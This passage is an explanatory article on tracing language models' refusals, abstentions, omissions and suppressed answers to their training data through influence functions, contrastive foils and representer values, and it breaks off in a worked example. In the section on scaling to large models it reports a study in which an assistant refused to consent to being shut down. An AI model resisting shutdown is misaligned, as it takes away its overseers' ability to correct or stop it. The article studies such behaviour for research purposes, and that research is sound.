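# Tracing a Language Model's Refusals and Omissions to Its Training Data

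## What it means to trace a refusal or omission to training data

Training data attribution scores a machine learning model's training examples by how much each one contributed to a chosen behavior. Developers can use it to debug models and choose training data, and it may one day help decide how to pay people whose work was used in training. Much of the recent research concerns language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and generate text by picking one token after another. Researchers have mostly used attribution to study why a model produced a given sentence. In principle, they can use the same tools to study why a model did not produce one, such as when it declined a request, answered "I don't know", left out a fact, or gave one reply when it could have given a better one.

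An investigator can measure the probability of a sentence that a model wrote. To study something the model left out, the investigator must first decide which missing sentence to measure, and that decision can change the result.

### Refusals, abstentions, omissions and suppressed completions

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, usually for safety or policy reasons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on paralyzing someone with a knife, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologized and said it could not and would not give such instructions.

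When a model abstains, it also declines to answer, but because nobody could answer the question reliably. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training set, in which a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and the reply is that a fictional character doesn't have one.

In an omission, the model leaves information out without telling the user. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, covers 99 heavily censored topics. For each topic, it compares the number of prompt-related keywords in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer) with the number in the answer. The reasoning contained more of them in nearly every case. These counts suggest that sensitive material comes up in the reasoning and is left out of a fluent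 answer, but they are not conclusive because a longer text has room for more keywords.

The last kind is a suppressed completion, in which the model doesn't decline to answer but gives a competing reply instead of one it could have given. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models and tested them on facts such as the capitals of countries. One model failed to rank Prague first for the Czech Republic. When the researchers removed the sentences about Warsaw and trained again, the model ranked Prague first. The text about Warsaw had suppressed the correct answer, even though no one had taught the first model to withhold it.

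Authors define refusal differently. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) counts as a refusal any case in which a model declines or fails to carry out an instruction in full. It sorts these cases into 16 categories, some about what a model should not do and others about what it cannot do. The "should not" cases correspond to refusals as defined above, and many of the "cannot" cases to abstentions. Responses can also be hard to classify in practice, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse. Li and colleagues therefore classified each response only by what it delivered. By that measure, 77% of the responses delivered nothing the prompt had asked for, and another 4% delivered only part of it.

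Refusals and abstentions come mainly from post-training, which turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example replies to prompts. If the dataset pairs harmful requests with "I can't help with that", the model becomes more likely to open its replies that way on similar requests. Pairing unanswerable questions with admissions of ignorance teaches abstention in the same way. Preference training uses preference pairs, which contain a prompt, an accepted reply and a rejected reply. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), shifts probability from the rejected reply toward the accepted one without a separate reward model. The difference between SFT and preference data matters for attribution because an SFT refusal example contains only the refusal, while a preference pair may also contain the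 answer that the model learned not to give.

Preference data can also teach a boundary that no one wrote down. According to von Recum and colleagues, annotators in Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant picked the better reply at each turn without a clear list of unsafe requests, so their choices defined harm implicitly. Preference data can also produce omissions if annotators favor replies that leave out a topic. But a model may equally omit facts because its training data never contained them, in which case there is no example to score.

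### Deriving the influence function

Attribution begins with a target function f(θ), which computes a number from the model's parameters θ, the values that training sets. The investigator wants to trace how this number depends on the training data. A typical target function is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular reply after a particular prompt.

The direct approach is to delete one training example, retrain the model, and measure how much f changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it requires a complete training run for each example. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, by approximating how f would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. Frank Hampel described the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

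Suppose the training set has N examples z₁, …, z_N, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, a number that is low when the model predicts that example well. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ)

Now give one example, zᵢ, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ)

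At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to every parameter, equals zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of its second derivatives. This is the rate at which the parameters shift. The chain rule converts it into a rate of change for any differentiable target function:

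I(zᵢ) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

Deleting an example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f from deleting zᵢ is −I(zᵢ)/N.

The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction of parameter space. A training example pushes the parameters along −∇L, toward values that fit it better. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters move only a little, because even a small move would worsen many predictions on the rest of the training data. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves them much further. For example, with a single parameter, a loss slope of −2, a target slope of 3 and a curvature of 4, the example's influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. If the curvature is 0.5 instead, the influence rises to 12.

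A training example with a positive score is called a proponent, and giving it more weight raises the target function. An example with a negative score is called an opponent, and giving it more weight lowers the function. Some authors, including Luo and colleagues, use "helpful" and "harmful" instead, which is awkward in safety research because a "harmful" example may be innocent text. Whether an example is a proponent also depends on the target, so a proponent of refusing is not necessarily an opponent of answering, as the numbers in the worked example below show. Opponents deserve particular attention when explaining why a reply did not appear, because they lower its probability.

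### Making it work on large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The usual workaround is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

The method treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The method assumes that these vectors are statistically independent, so it approximates the layer's block of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and its exact block would have about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices together have about 34 million, and inverting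 each of them separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions that the two matrices imply but remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence-function studies were image models with 300 million. In their best-known query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages had little in common with the reply beyond short strings such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages were related to the reply in theme. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which a computer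 named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay.

That study left most of the present question open. Grosse and colleagues looked only for passages that made the reply more likely, not for opponents. They also traced influence through pretrained models, although the assistant that wrote the reply had been fine-tuned. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, names fine-tuning as the next step.

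Compute remains a constraint because an investigator needs the gradient of every candidate training example. Calculating these gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. In July 2026 Rosser and Lee reported, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, that scoring 25,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC took about two hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips, which was still more compute than any of their other methods used.

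The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the minimum is unique, but large networks usually satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a modified Hessian that always has an inverse. They interpret the resulting score as an estimate of how the model would change if it fitted one example better while staying close to its present parameters and predictions. This differs somewhat from the effect of retraining without the example. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate of this leave-one-out effect might be of limited use, because the effect varies with the randomness of training and can miss what groups of examples do together.

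Some methods avoid the Hessian altogether. As a network reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A probe is a direction in the space of activations that scores how strongly a text shows some property. Rosser and Lee had a model write texts that did and did not show a behavior, and fitted a direction w that separates the two sets. They then scored each training document x as

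s(x) = ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the document's average activation, μ is the average over all training documents, and ŵ is w scaled to length one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into thousands of separate signals, or features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many have a recognizable meaning. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, describe one that responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. A high probe score shows that a document resembles the behavior. It does not by itself show that the document caused it. Another family of methods, based on representer values, writes an output score as a weighted sum over training examples.

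### Why a refusal is a hard target

A target function has to be a number, such as the probability of a typical refusal phrase. No single phrase covers all refusals, though, because their wording varies and changes over time. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but the share had fallen to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. A target function built on "I'm sorry" would work fairly well for the older models but miss nearly every refusal by the newer ones. About one refusal in ten also contained no direct statement of refusal, so the reader had to infer it.

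Even a refusal phrase that suits the model can have a tiny probability. Habibi and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave "I can't" a low log-probability even on prompts it refused. On their main set of harmful prompts, the threshold that best separated refused from answered prompts was near −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. Such a number may still be useful for ranking prompts, but it is not the probability that the model will refuse.

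Averaging over many target replies helps account for their variety. The influence formula is linear in f, so the influence on the average reply is the average of the separate influences. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of toxic language, combines gradients over a diverse set of toxic texts, on the grounds that no single query captures the whole behavior. Luo and colleagues used 300 abstention queries in the same way, averaging the log-probability per token so that long replies would not dominate.

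Refusals are also formulaic, a problem that averaging does not solve. Suppose the target is "I can't help with that" after a question about picking locks. Every training example that ends in those words raises the probability of the same tokens, whether its prompt concerned explosives, a prescription or a celebrity's home address. The highest-ranked examples may therefore be refusals in general, which explain how the model learned the phrase but not why it used it in response to this question. Work on factual questions suggests that this kind of shallow match is common. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". For their model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of these sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

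Contrastive attribution tries to cancel the shared material by tracing the difference between the actual reply and a foil, a reply the model did not give. Sindlinger and colleagues had ready-made foils because their test sentences came in near-identical pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself", and they knew in advance which sentence was correct. For some kinds of sentence, the correct one alone gave much the same ranking, but for reflexive pronouns like these the contrast was essential. By contrast, a refusal and a full answer to the same question may share hardly a word, and many answers are possible, so the investigator has to write a foil or take one from another model.

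An ordinary chat model must settle whether to refuse before the first token of its reply, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and the outcome can take shape there. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five replies from each chain. Once they held the chain fixed, the replies to a prompt varied much less between refusing and complying, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the chain almost fully determined the outcome. Small differences in the chain's wording could decide whether the model refused. On a prompt about identity theft, one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 complied almost every time when its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit" the crime, but refused in all 15 trials when the opening sentence was about someone asking for instructions.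 A target function that takes the reasoning as given and scores only the visible reply would probably miss the training examples that mattered, because those examples acted on the reasoning.

### One removal, several verdicts

A small invented case shows how much depends on the target function. Suppose a model can respond to a certain question in three ways. It refuses with probability 0.6, deflects (by changing the subject, say) with probability 0.3, and answers with probability 0.1. An investigator removes a set of training examples and trains again, and the probabilities become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms:

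| Target function | Before | After | Change | What the removed examples seemed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log P(refuse) | −0.51 | −1.61 | −1.10 | Support refusal |
| log P(answer) | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0 | Nothing |
| log [P(answer) / P(refuse)] | −1.79 | −0.69 | +1.10 | Hold the answer back, relative to refusal |
| log [P(answer) / P(deflect)] | −1.10 | −1.95 | −0.85 | Favor the answer over deflection |

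All four rows correctly describe the same data. The removed examples explain much of why the model refused, but not why users failed to get an answer, since the chance of getting one is one in ten both before and after the removal. The third row is the easiest to misread. A log-ratio is the difference between two log-probabilities, and here its entire rise comes from the drop in the probability of refusal. Someone who saw only the +1.10 might report that removing the examples made the model more likely to answer, when it only replaced refusals with evasions.

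The final measurement can mislead in the same way as the target function. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a second language model to grade replies from 0 to 100, with instructions to give complete refusals, deflections and non-answers all a 0. That is sensible for finding out whether a model answered, but in the invented case it would give nine replies in ten a 0 both times and show no effect. Deflections are common enough for this to matter. Li and colleagues found that 39% of non-compliant responses offered a safer substitute for what the prompt had asked for.

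### The retraining test

Influence scores and probe scores are predictions, which an investigator can check with a retraining test. The investigator deletes or alters the examples that a method flagged, trains again from the same starting model with the same settings, and measures whether the behavior changes. Deleting any data weakens what a model learns, so a drop in refusals is not enough to show that the method flagged the right examples. The investigator repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen examples, and an attribution method has to beat this random-removal baseline.

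A trial by Rosser and Lee shows why the baseline is needed. They trained a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the rate to 12.2%, but removing 6,000 at random lowered it to 13.9%, so the influence scores did only a little better than chance. The behavior could be removed, since the rate fell to zero when a language model read the examples and picked which ones to remove.

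Influence functions have also done poorly in other tests on language models. *IF-GUIDE* reports that removing the training texts with the highest standard influence scores and retraining a small model from scratch did not effectively reduce toxic output. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor performance in most of the settings it covers. This may be partly because the formula describes the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, whereas a removal test deletes hundreds or thousands of examples at once.

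A fair comparison also has to control for chance, because two training runs on nearly the same data can produce models that behave differently. Luo and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed across runs, drew several random sets instead of one, and tracked the behavior throughout training so that their conclusion would not depend on chance variation at the final checkpoint.

Sindlinger and colleagues began by removing all the training sentences they could find with a given property. They retrained the model, checked that it no longer showed what it had learned from those sentences, and then tested whether influence scores ranked them highly. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negative context, removal cut accuracy from 86% to 54% in a test where guessing yields 50%, which showed that the ability came from the removed sentences. Yet at most about half of the ten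 top-ranked sentences for such queries were among those removed. Many of the others were indirectly relevant, for instance because they contained a negation.

The result for facts was different, and it shows why a failed retraining test is hard to interpret. The researchers removed the sentences in which both names in a fact appeared, along with many that mentioned only one of them. Accuracy on facts with enough support in their main corpus fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and a model can also reach the right answer from related facts or from how often a name appears. Deleting the examples flagged for a refusal could likewise change little, even if they contributed to it, because the model may learn the refusal equally well from thousands of others.

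## Wrong facts in news summaries: tracing why the right answer was not given

A model that summarizes news articles sometimes puts the wrong name in an otherwise accurate sentence, even though the right name is in the article. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) traced such mistakes to training data by comparing the model's summary with a corrected version, called the foil. Little earlier work had studied contrastive scores like these. The experiments used BART, a 2019 Facebook language model that is tiny by current standards, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still in use and is the simplest way to investigate why a model did not give a particular reply.

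### Subtracting the influence on the correction

Let x be the article, ŷ the summary that the model wrote, and y the corrected summary. The contrastive influence of a training example z is

C(z) = I(z; ŷ) − I(z; y)

where I(z; ŷ) is the influence of z on the log-probability of ŷ. Since influence is linear in the target function, C(z) is also the influence of z on the log-ratio of the two probabilities. Examples with high scores push the model toward the error and away from the correction.

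Suppose a model reads an article about England's women's football team and writes "China have reached the quarter-finals". An editor changes "China" to "England". Training on an ordinary article about a football tournament might raise the log-probability of both sentences by 5 (in arbitrary units), because both use the vocabulary and style of such articles. The article's contrastive score is its effect on the wrong sentence minus its effect on the corrected one, or 5 − 5 = 0. A faulty training example, which pairs an article about England with a summary about China, might raise the log-probability of the wrong sentence by 4 and lower that of the corrected one by 1. Its score is 4 − (−1) = 5. The football article would rank first by influence on the error alone, but the faulty example ranks first by contrastive score.

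The same difficulty arises when researchers attribute a model's next word to the words of its prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scores for a single output token mix several factors, such as grammar and meaning, and that comparing the token with an alternative helps to separate them.

With only two possible outputs, the subtraction changes nothing important. If the model gives the wrong class probability p, the right class has probability 1 − p, and

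∇[log p − log(1 − p)] = ∇log p / (1 − p)

For a given query, 1 − p is constant, so every training example's score grows by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. At p = 0.8, for instance, each contrastive score is five times the ordinary one. But a summarizer chooses among an enormous number of sentences, so removing a training example could replace "China" with "France" instead of "England", much as deflections replaced refusals in the earlier three-reply example. This is why Ladhak and colleagues considered the contrast unnecessary for classifiers with few classes but critical for generated text.

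### Finding planted errors

To avoid computing a gradient for every training example, Ladhak and colleagues made two copies of the model. They trained one for a few steps on the corrected summaries, giving parameters θ_y, and the other on the erroneous summaries, giving θ_ŷ. They then scored each training example by the difference in its loss:

score(z) = L(z, θ_y) − L(z, θ_ŷ)

An example that taught the error fits the corrected copy worse than the other copy, so its score is positive. For small enough steps, the score is proportional to the contrastive influence computed without the Hessian. Finally, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to rank the whole training set.

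The researchers planted errors in XSum, a dataset of about 204,000 news articles with short summaries, so that they would know which examples were at fault. They picked four pairs of places, such as England and China. Wherever England appeared in both an article and its summary, they changed it to China in the summary with a probability of one half. The four swaps affected about 3% of the training data in total. After training, they took five summaries showing each error and changed the name back to make the foils.

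The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every planted error ranks above every other example. The contrastive method averaged 93 over the four swaps. BM25, a standard keyword search, averaged 13. TracIn, an influence method that compares gradients at several points during training and ignores the Hessian, scored 3. A random ranking would score about 1.

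Most of the gain came from the contrast. On the swap of London for Belfast, the full method scored 96 and the version without the classifier scored 86, but gradient steps without the contrast scored only 18. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87. The conditions were favorable, though, because each foil exactly reversed the substitution the researchers had planted.

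### Cleaning the data and training again

Ladhak and colleagues also looked for errors that nobody had planted. In summaries of New York Times articles, they counted a person's name as a hallucination if it did not appear in the article. They edited 20 faulty summaries by hand, ranked the training data, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The original model hallucinated names in 18.1% of its summaries. BARTScore, in the table below, is a baseline that compares texts by the model's internal representations of them.

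| Method used to choose examples | Hallucination rate after removing 20,000 | After removing 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive attribution | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| BARTScore | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| BM25 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |

The much-quoted 70% reduction, from 18.1% to 5.2%, required removing 50,000 training examples. Removing 20,000 reduced the rate by 34%. Name-detection software found about 23,000 training summaries with unsupported names, and removing those lowered the rate to 7.1%. The experiment had no random-removal baseline, but removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn barely changed the rate, which partly fills that gap because it suggests that shrinking the training set has little effect by itself. Detection was much weaker than for planted errors, scoring 45 on the same measure, compared with 18 for a random ranking and 22 for the best baseline.

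The cleaning lowered the hallucination rate, but it replaced invented names with omissions and lost some correct names too. The newspaper's own summaries often begin with a writer's name ("Peter Marks reviews..."), and the model had learned to supply one whether or not it appeared in the article. The hand-edited foils deleted the name, so the cleaning led the model to omit names as well. In the sample outputs, the cleaned model wrote "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play" and dropped the columnist George Vecsey from another summary, although the original model had named him correctly.

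In the other dataset, E2E, the task is to turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. One faulty description left out that a coffee shop was family-friendly, and the corrected version included it. The method uses such a pair to trace an omission. Using five corrected descriptions, it found enough faulty training data that removing it cut the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%. Removing the same number of examples with TracIn cut the rate to 5.1%, and using hand-written rules to spot faulty data cut it to 1.4%. These rates combine omitted facts with invented ones, so they don't show how well the method worked on omissions alone.

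### Later tests of the contrast

Other researchers have reused parts of this work. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) tests a newer method on the same four place-name swaps, on the grounds that retraining a large model without each example is impractical. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also compares training losses under two adjusted copies of a model, one moved toward an output and the other away from it. *LLM Attributor* (2024) describes a tool in which the user edits a reply to make the foil. In its example, a model sometimes gives dry weather as the cause of the 2023 Hawaii wildfires and sometimes gives directed-energy weapons, and a developer compares the training articles behind each explanation.

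The best recent evidence from retraining is a study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Dai and colleagues used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and scored training sentences by their influence on the loss −log σ(m), where m is the grammatical sentence's log-probability minus the ungrammatical one's and σ is the logistic function. This loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.02 when m is 4, so the scores depend mostly on pairs about which the model is unsure. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the training sentences that showed it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the model. In every case, accuracy fell further than after removing a matched random set, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences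 chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found generally useful text. But they did not compare these scores with scores for the grammatical sentence alone, so the result supports the whole procedure more than it supports subtracting the ungrammatical sentence's log-probability.

Sindlinger and colleagues made that comparison. The contrast was essential for words like "anymore" but made little difference for facts. Even with it, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its names, and the figure was 26% for the model trained on Wikipedia. Facts that a model learns from ordinary text are evidently much harder to trace than errors planted in thousands of summaries.

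### Why this rather than that

Philosophers studied such comparisons well before machine learning researchers did. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that a cause may explain an event relative to one alternative (a "foil") but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. A failure to store food might explain that.

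Lipton argues that explaining why one outcome occurred does not necessarily explain why an incompatible outcome did not. His example is a race that only one runner can win. If Johnson took steroids, that explains why Johnson won rather than Christie only if Christie did not take them too. On Lipton's account, an explanation should cite a cause that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, the outcome that did not occur. Contrastive influence applies a similar test numerically, giving a score of zero to a training example that supports both replies equally. Lipton does not settle how to explain an outcome when several differences work against each other, which is the normal situation in a training set with thousands of proponents and opponents.

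Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, object that a list of influential examples leaves out what the examples are being contrasted with. They imagine a classifier that labels a cat a carnivore, and an attribution method that returns a training image of a tiger. A user may conclude that the model generalized from tigers to cats. If the classifier then labels a lion a non-carnivore and the method returns the same tiger, the user may take it as a contrast and wonder why the model treated the lion differently. An influence score has a precise meaning, since it compares training with and without the tiger, but the image alone doesn't convey it. Stating the intended contrast removes some of the ambiguity, but the user still has to guess whether the model relied on the tiger's stripes, its membership of the cat family or something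 else.

Jacovi and colleagues also use the computer scientist Tim Miller's distinction between counterfactual and bifactual questions, which is useful for refusals. "Why did the model refuse this request instead of answering it?" is a counterfactual question. A bifactual question compares two things that both happened, such as a model refusing one request and answering a similar one.

### Choosing a foil for a refusal

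A wrong name in a summary has an obvious correction, but a refusal could be replaced by several kinds of answer. Suppose a chat model refuses to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A full answer would name the products and the gases they produce, a partial answer might only warn against mixing bleach with anything, and a safe redirection might give the number of a poison helpline. The table uses each of these answers as a foil and gives invented influence scores for three training examples. Each score is the example's influence on the refusal minus its influence on the foil.

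| Training example | Refusal alone | Against a full answer | Against a partial answer | Against a redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to explain how to make toxic gas | 4 | 4 − (−3) = 7 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Refusal that adds a helpline number | 3 | 3 − (−2) = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| One-line refusal of an unrelated request | 3 | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 3 − (−2) = 5 | 3 − (−1) = 4 |

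The refusal about toxic gas ranks first when the foil is a full answer, but the one-line refusal ranks first for the other two foils. The helpline example changes sign because it favors refusing over answering in full, but redirecting over refusing. A developer who deleted it to get more answers might therefore also get fewer redirections.

It helps to look at both numbers in each subtraction. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, distinguishing effects that two classes share, effects on only one class, and effects that push the two in opposite directions. In the table, the toxic-gas example raises the refusal and lowers the full answer, but it raises both the refusal and the redirection. The scores of 7 and 2 therefore differ in the kind of effect as well as the amount.

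Ladhak and colleagues chose the valid summary closest to the incorrect one, so the two shared almost every word. For a refusal, that rule would probably select another short, apologetic reply, such as a redirection, but the investigator may want to know why the model didn't give a full answer. If the refusal is compared with a full answer instead, the two share few words, so the subtraction no longer cancels style, and examples that merely teach the refusal phrase keep their high scores.

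In a bifactual comparison, the investigator would score each training example's influence on the same refusal after two similar requests, one that the model refused and one that it answered, and subtract the second score from the first. This would largely cancel the influence of examples that teach the refusal phrase in general, leaving those that link it to the refused request. The result would explain why the model refused one request and answered the other, but not what it would have said if it had not refused.

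Good foils can be scarce even when a correct answer exists. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced failures on four benchmarks to words in the prompt instead of to training data. They required a foil token that led the model to a correct answer when it replaced the first wrong token. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures yielded a usable pair. In 12 cases they also tried looser foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important prompt tokens stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but every foil replaced a single wrong token, and the foils differed from one another much less than an answer differs from a redirection.

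Preference pairs avoid some of the difficulty because the rejected reply can serve as the foil. For other refusals, an investigator can repeat the attribution with several foils and see which examples rank highly with all of them. Ladhak and colleagues assumed that the model's mistakes came from faulty training data, and they were unsure whether removing examples would help when a mistake came from a misleading pattern in sound data. Whatever the foil, though, the examples behind an unwanted refusal may be good refusals of dangerous requests, and deleting them could make the model answer those requests too.

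## Representer points: training examples that hold an answer back

A contrastive score needs a foil, which someone has to write or find. An image classifier already provides foils, because it computes a score for every class, including the ones it doesn't choose. An investigator can therefore ask which training images kept the right class's score low. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to write a class score as a sum with one term for each training example. The negative terms belong to examples that pushed the score down. Nearly all of the paper's tests used images, but the sum makes it unusually clear what it means for training data to suppress an answer.

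### A class score as a sum over training examples

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its feature vector f, and the last layer multiplies f by a weight matrix W. The product Wf contains one score for each class, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

The method requires a penalty on large weights in the last layer, known as L2 regularization. With n training examples and a penalty of strength λ, training minimizes

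(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Let gᵢ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the example's class scores. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to W is gᵢfᵢᵀ. At a stationary point the total gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0, and so W = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Multiplying W by the features fₜ of a new input gives its score for class j:

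scoreⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ (fᵢ · fₜ)

Each term, called a representer value, is a training example's coefficient multiplied by the similarity between its features and those of the new input. An example matters for a prediction only if both are sizable. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory.

For the usual cross-entropy loss, the coefficient is

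αᵢⱼ = (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) / (2λn)

where yᵢⱼ is 1 if example i has the label j and 0 otherwise, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the trained model gives to class j on that example. An image with the label "zebra" thus has a negative coefficient for the antelope class. If the model gives "antelope" a probability of 0.2 on that image, the coefficient is 200 times as large as it would be at a probability of 0.001. The strongest inhibitors of a class are images that the model could easily take for that class but that carry another label.

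Representer values are fast to calculate because they don't require a Hessian. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while representer values took 0.1 seconds after about seven seconds of preparation for the whole test set.

### An antelope mistaken for a deer

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to an animal photograph classifier with over 90% accuracy. For a picture of three grizzly bears, the top excitatory images were similar pictures of grizzlies, and the top inhibitory images looked much the same but showed other species. For a rhino, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras.

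The classifier got 15 of 181 test images of antelopes wrong, labeling 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. All four showed an antelope but were labeled as a different animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside something larger. They suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

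The explanation is plausible, but it was not tested by removing the four images and retraining. It also explains only why the antelope score was low, not why the model chose "deer" over the other animals. The method could address this with little extra work, because the difference between two class scores is also a sum over training examples. For deer and antelope, the coefficient is αᵢ,deer − αᵢ,antelope, and any other two classes can be compared the same way.

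The labels affect the coefficients less directly than the example suggests. The classifier had been trained without the required penalty, so Yeh and colleagues refitted its last layer to reproduce the original model's probabilities instead of the labels. Each coefficient is then proportional to the difference between the original probability and the refitted one, so a wrong label affects it only through what the original model learned from that label.

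"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" does report retraining a model in a separate test on mislabeled data. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of automobile and horse images, which left a simple classifier with 55% accuracy. They then corrected labels in the order each method recommended. Ranking by coefficient size found as many wrong labels as influence functions did and led to higher accuracy than they did after retraining, and both methods beat a random order. This supports using the coefficients to find bad labels, but it is weaker evidence that the inhibitory examples for a particular image caused the model to reject a class.

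### A refusal with two training examples

The same arithmetic applies to a small refusal classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each prompt a refusal score s and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its training set has two prompts, one paired with a refusal and the other with an answer. Their feature vectors are orthonormal, so each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. Let 2λn = 1.

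The coefficient of the refused prompt equals 1 minus the model's probability of refusing it. The answered prompt adds nothing to its score, so the score is simply its own coefficient a. This gives

a = 1 / (1 + eᵃ), and so a ≈ 0.401

By symmetry, the coefficient of the answered prompt is −0.401. Now a user sends a new prompt with a similarity of 0.8 to the refused prompt and 0.5 to the answered one. Its refusal score is

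0.401 × 0.8 − 0.401 × 0.5 ≈ 0.321 − 0.201 = 0.12

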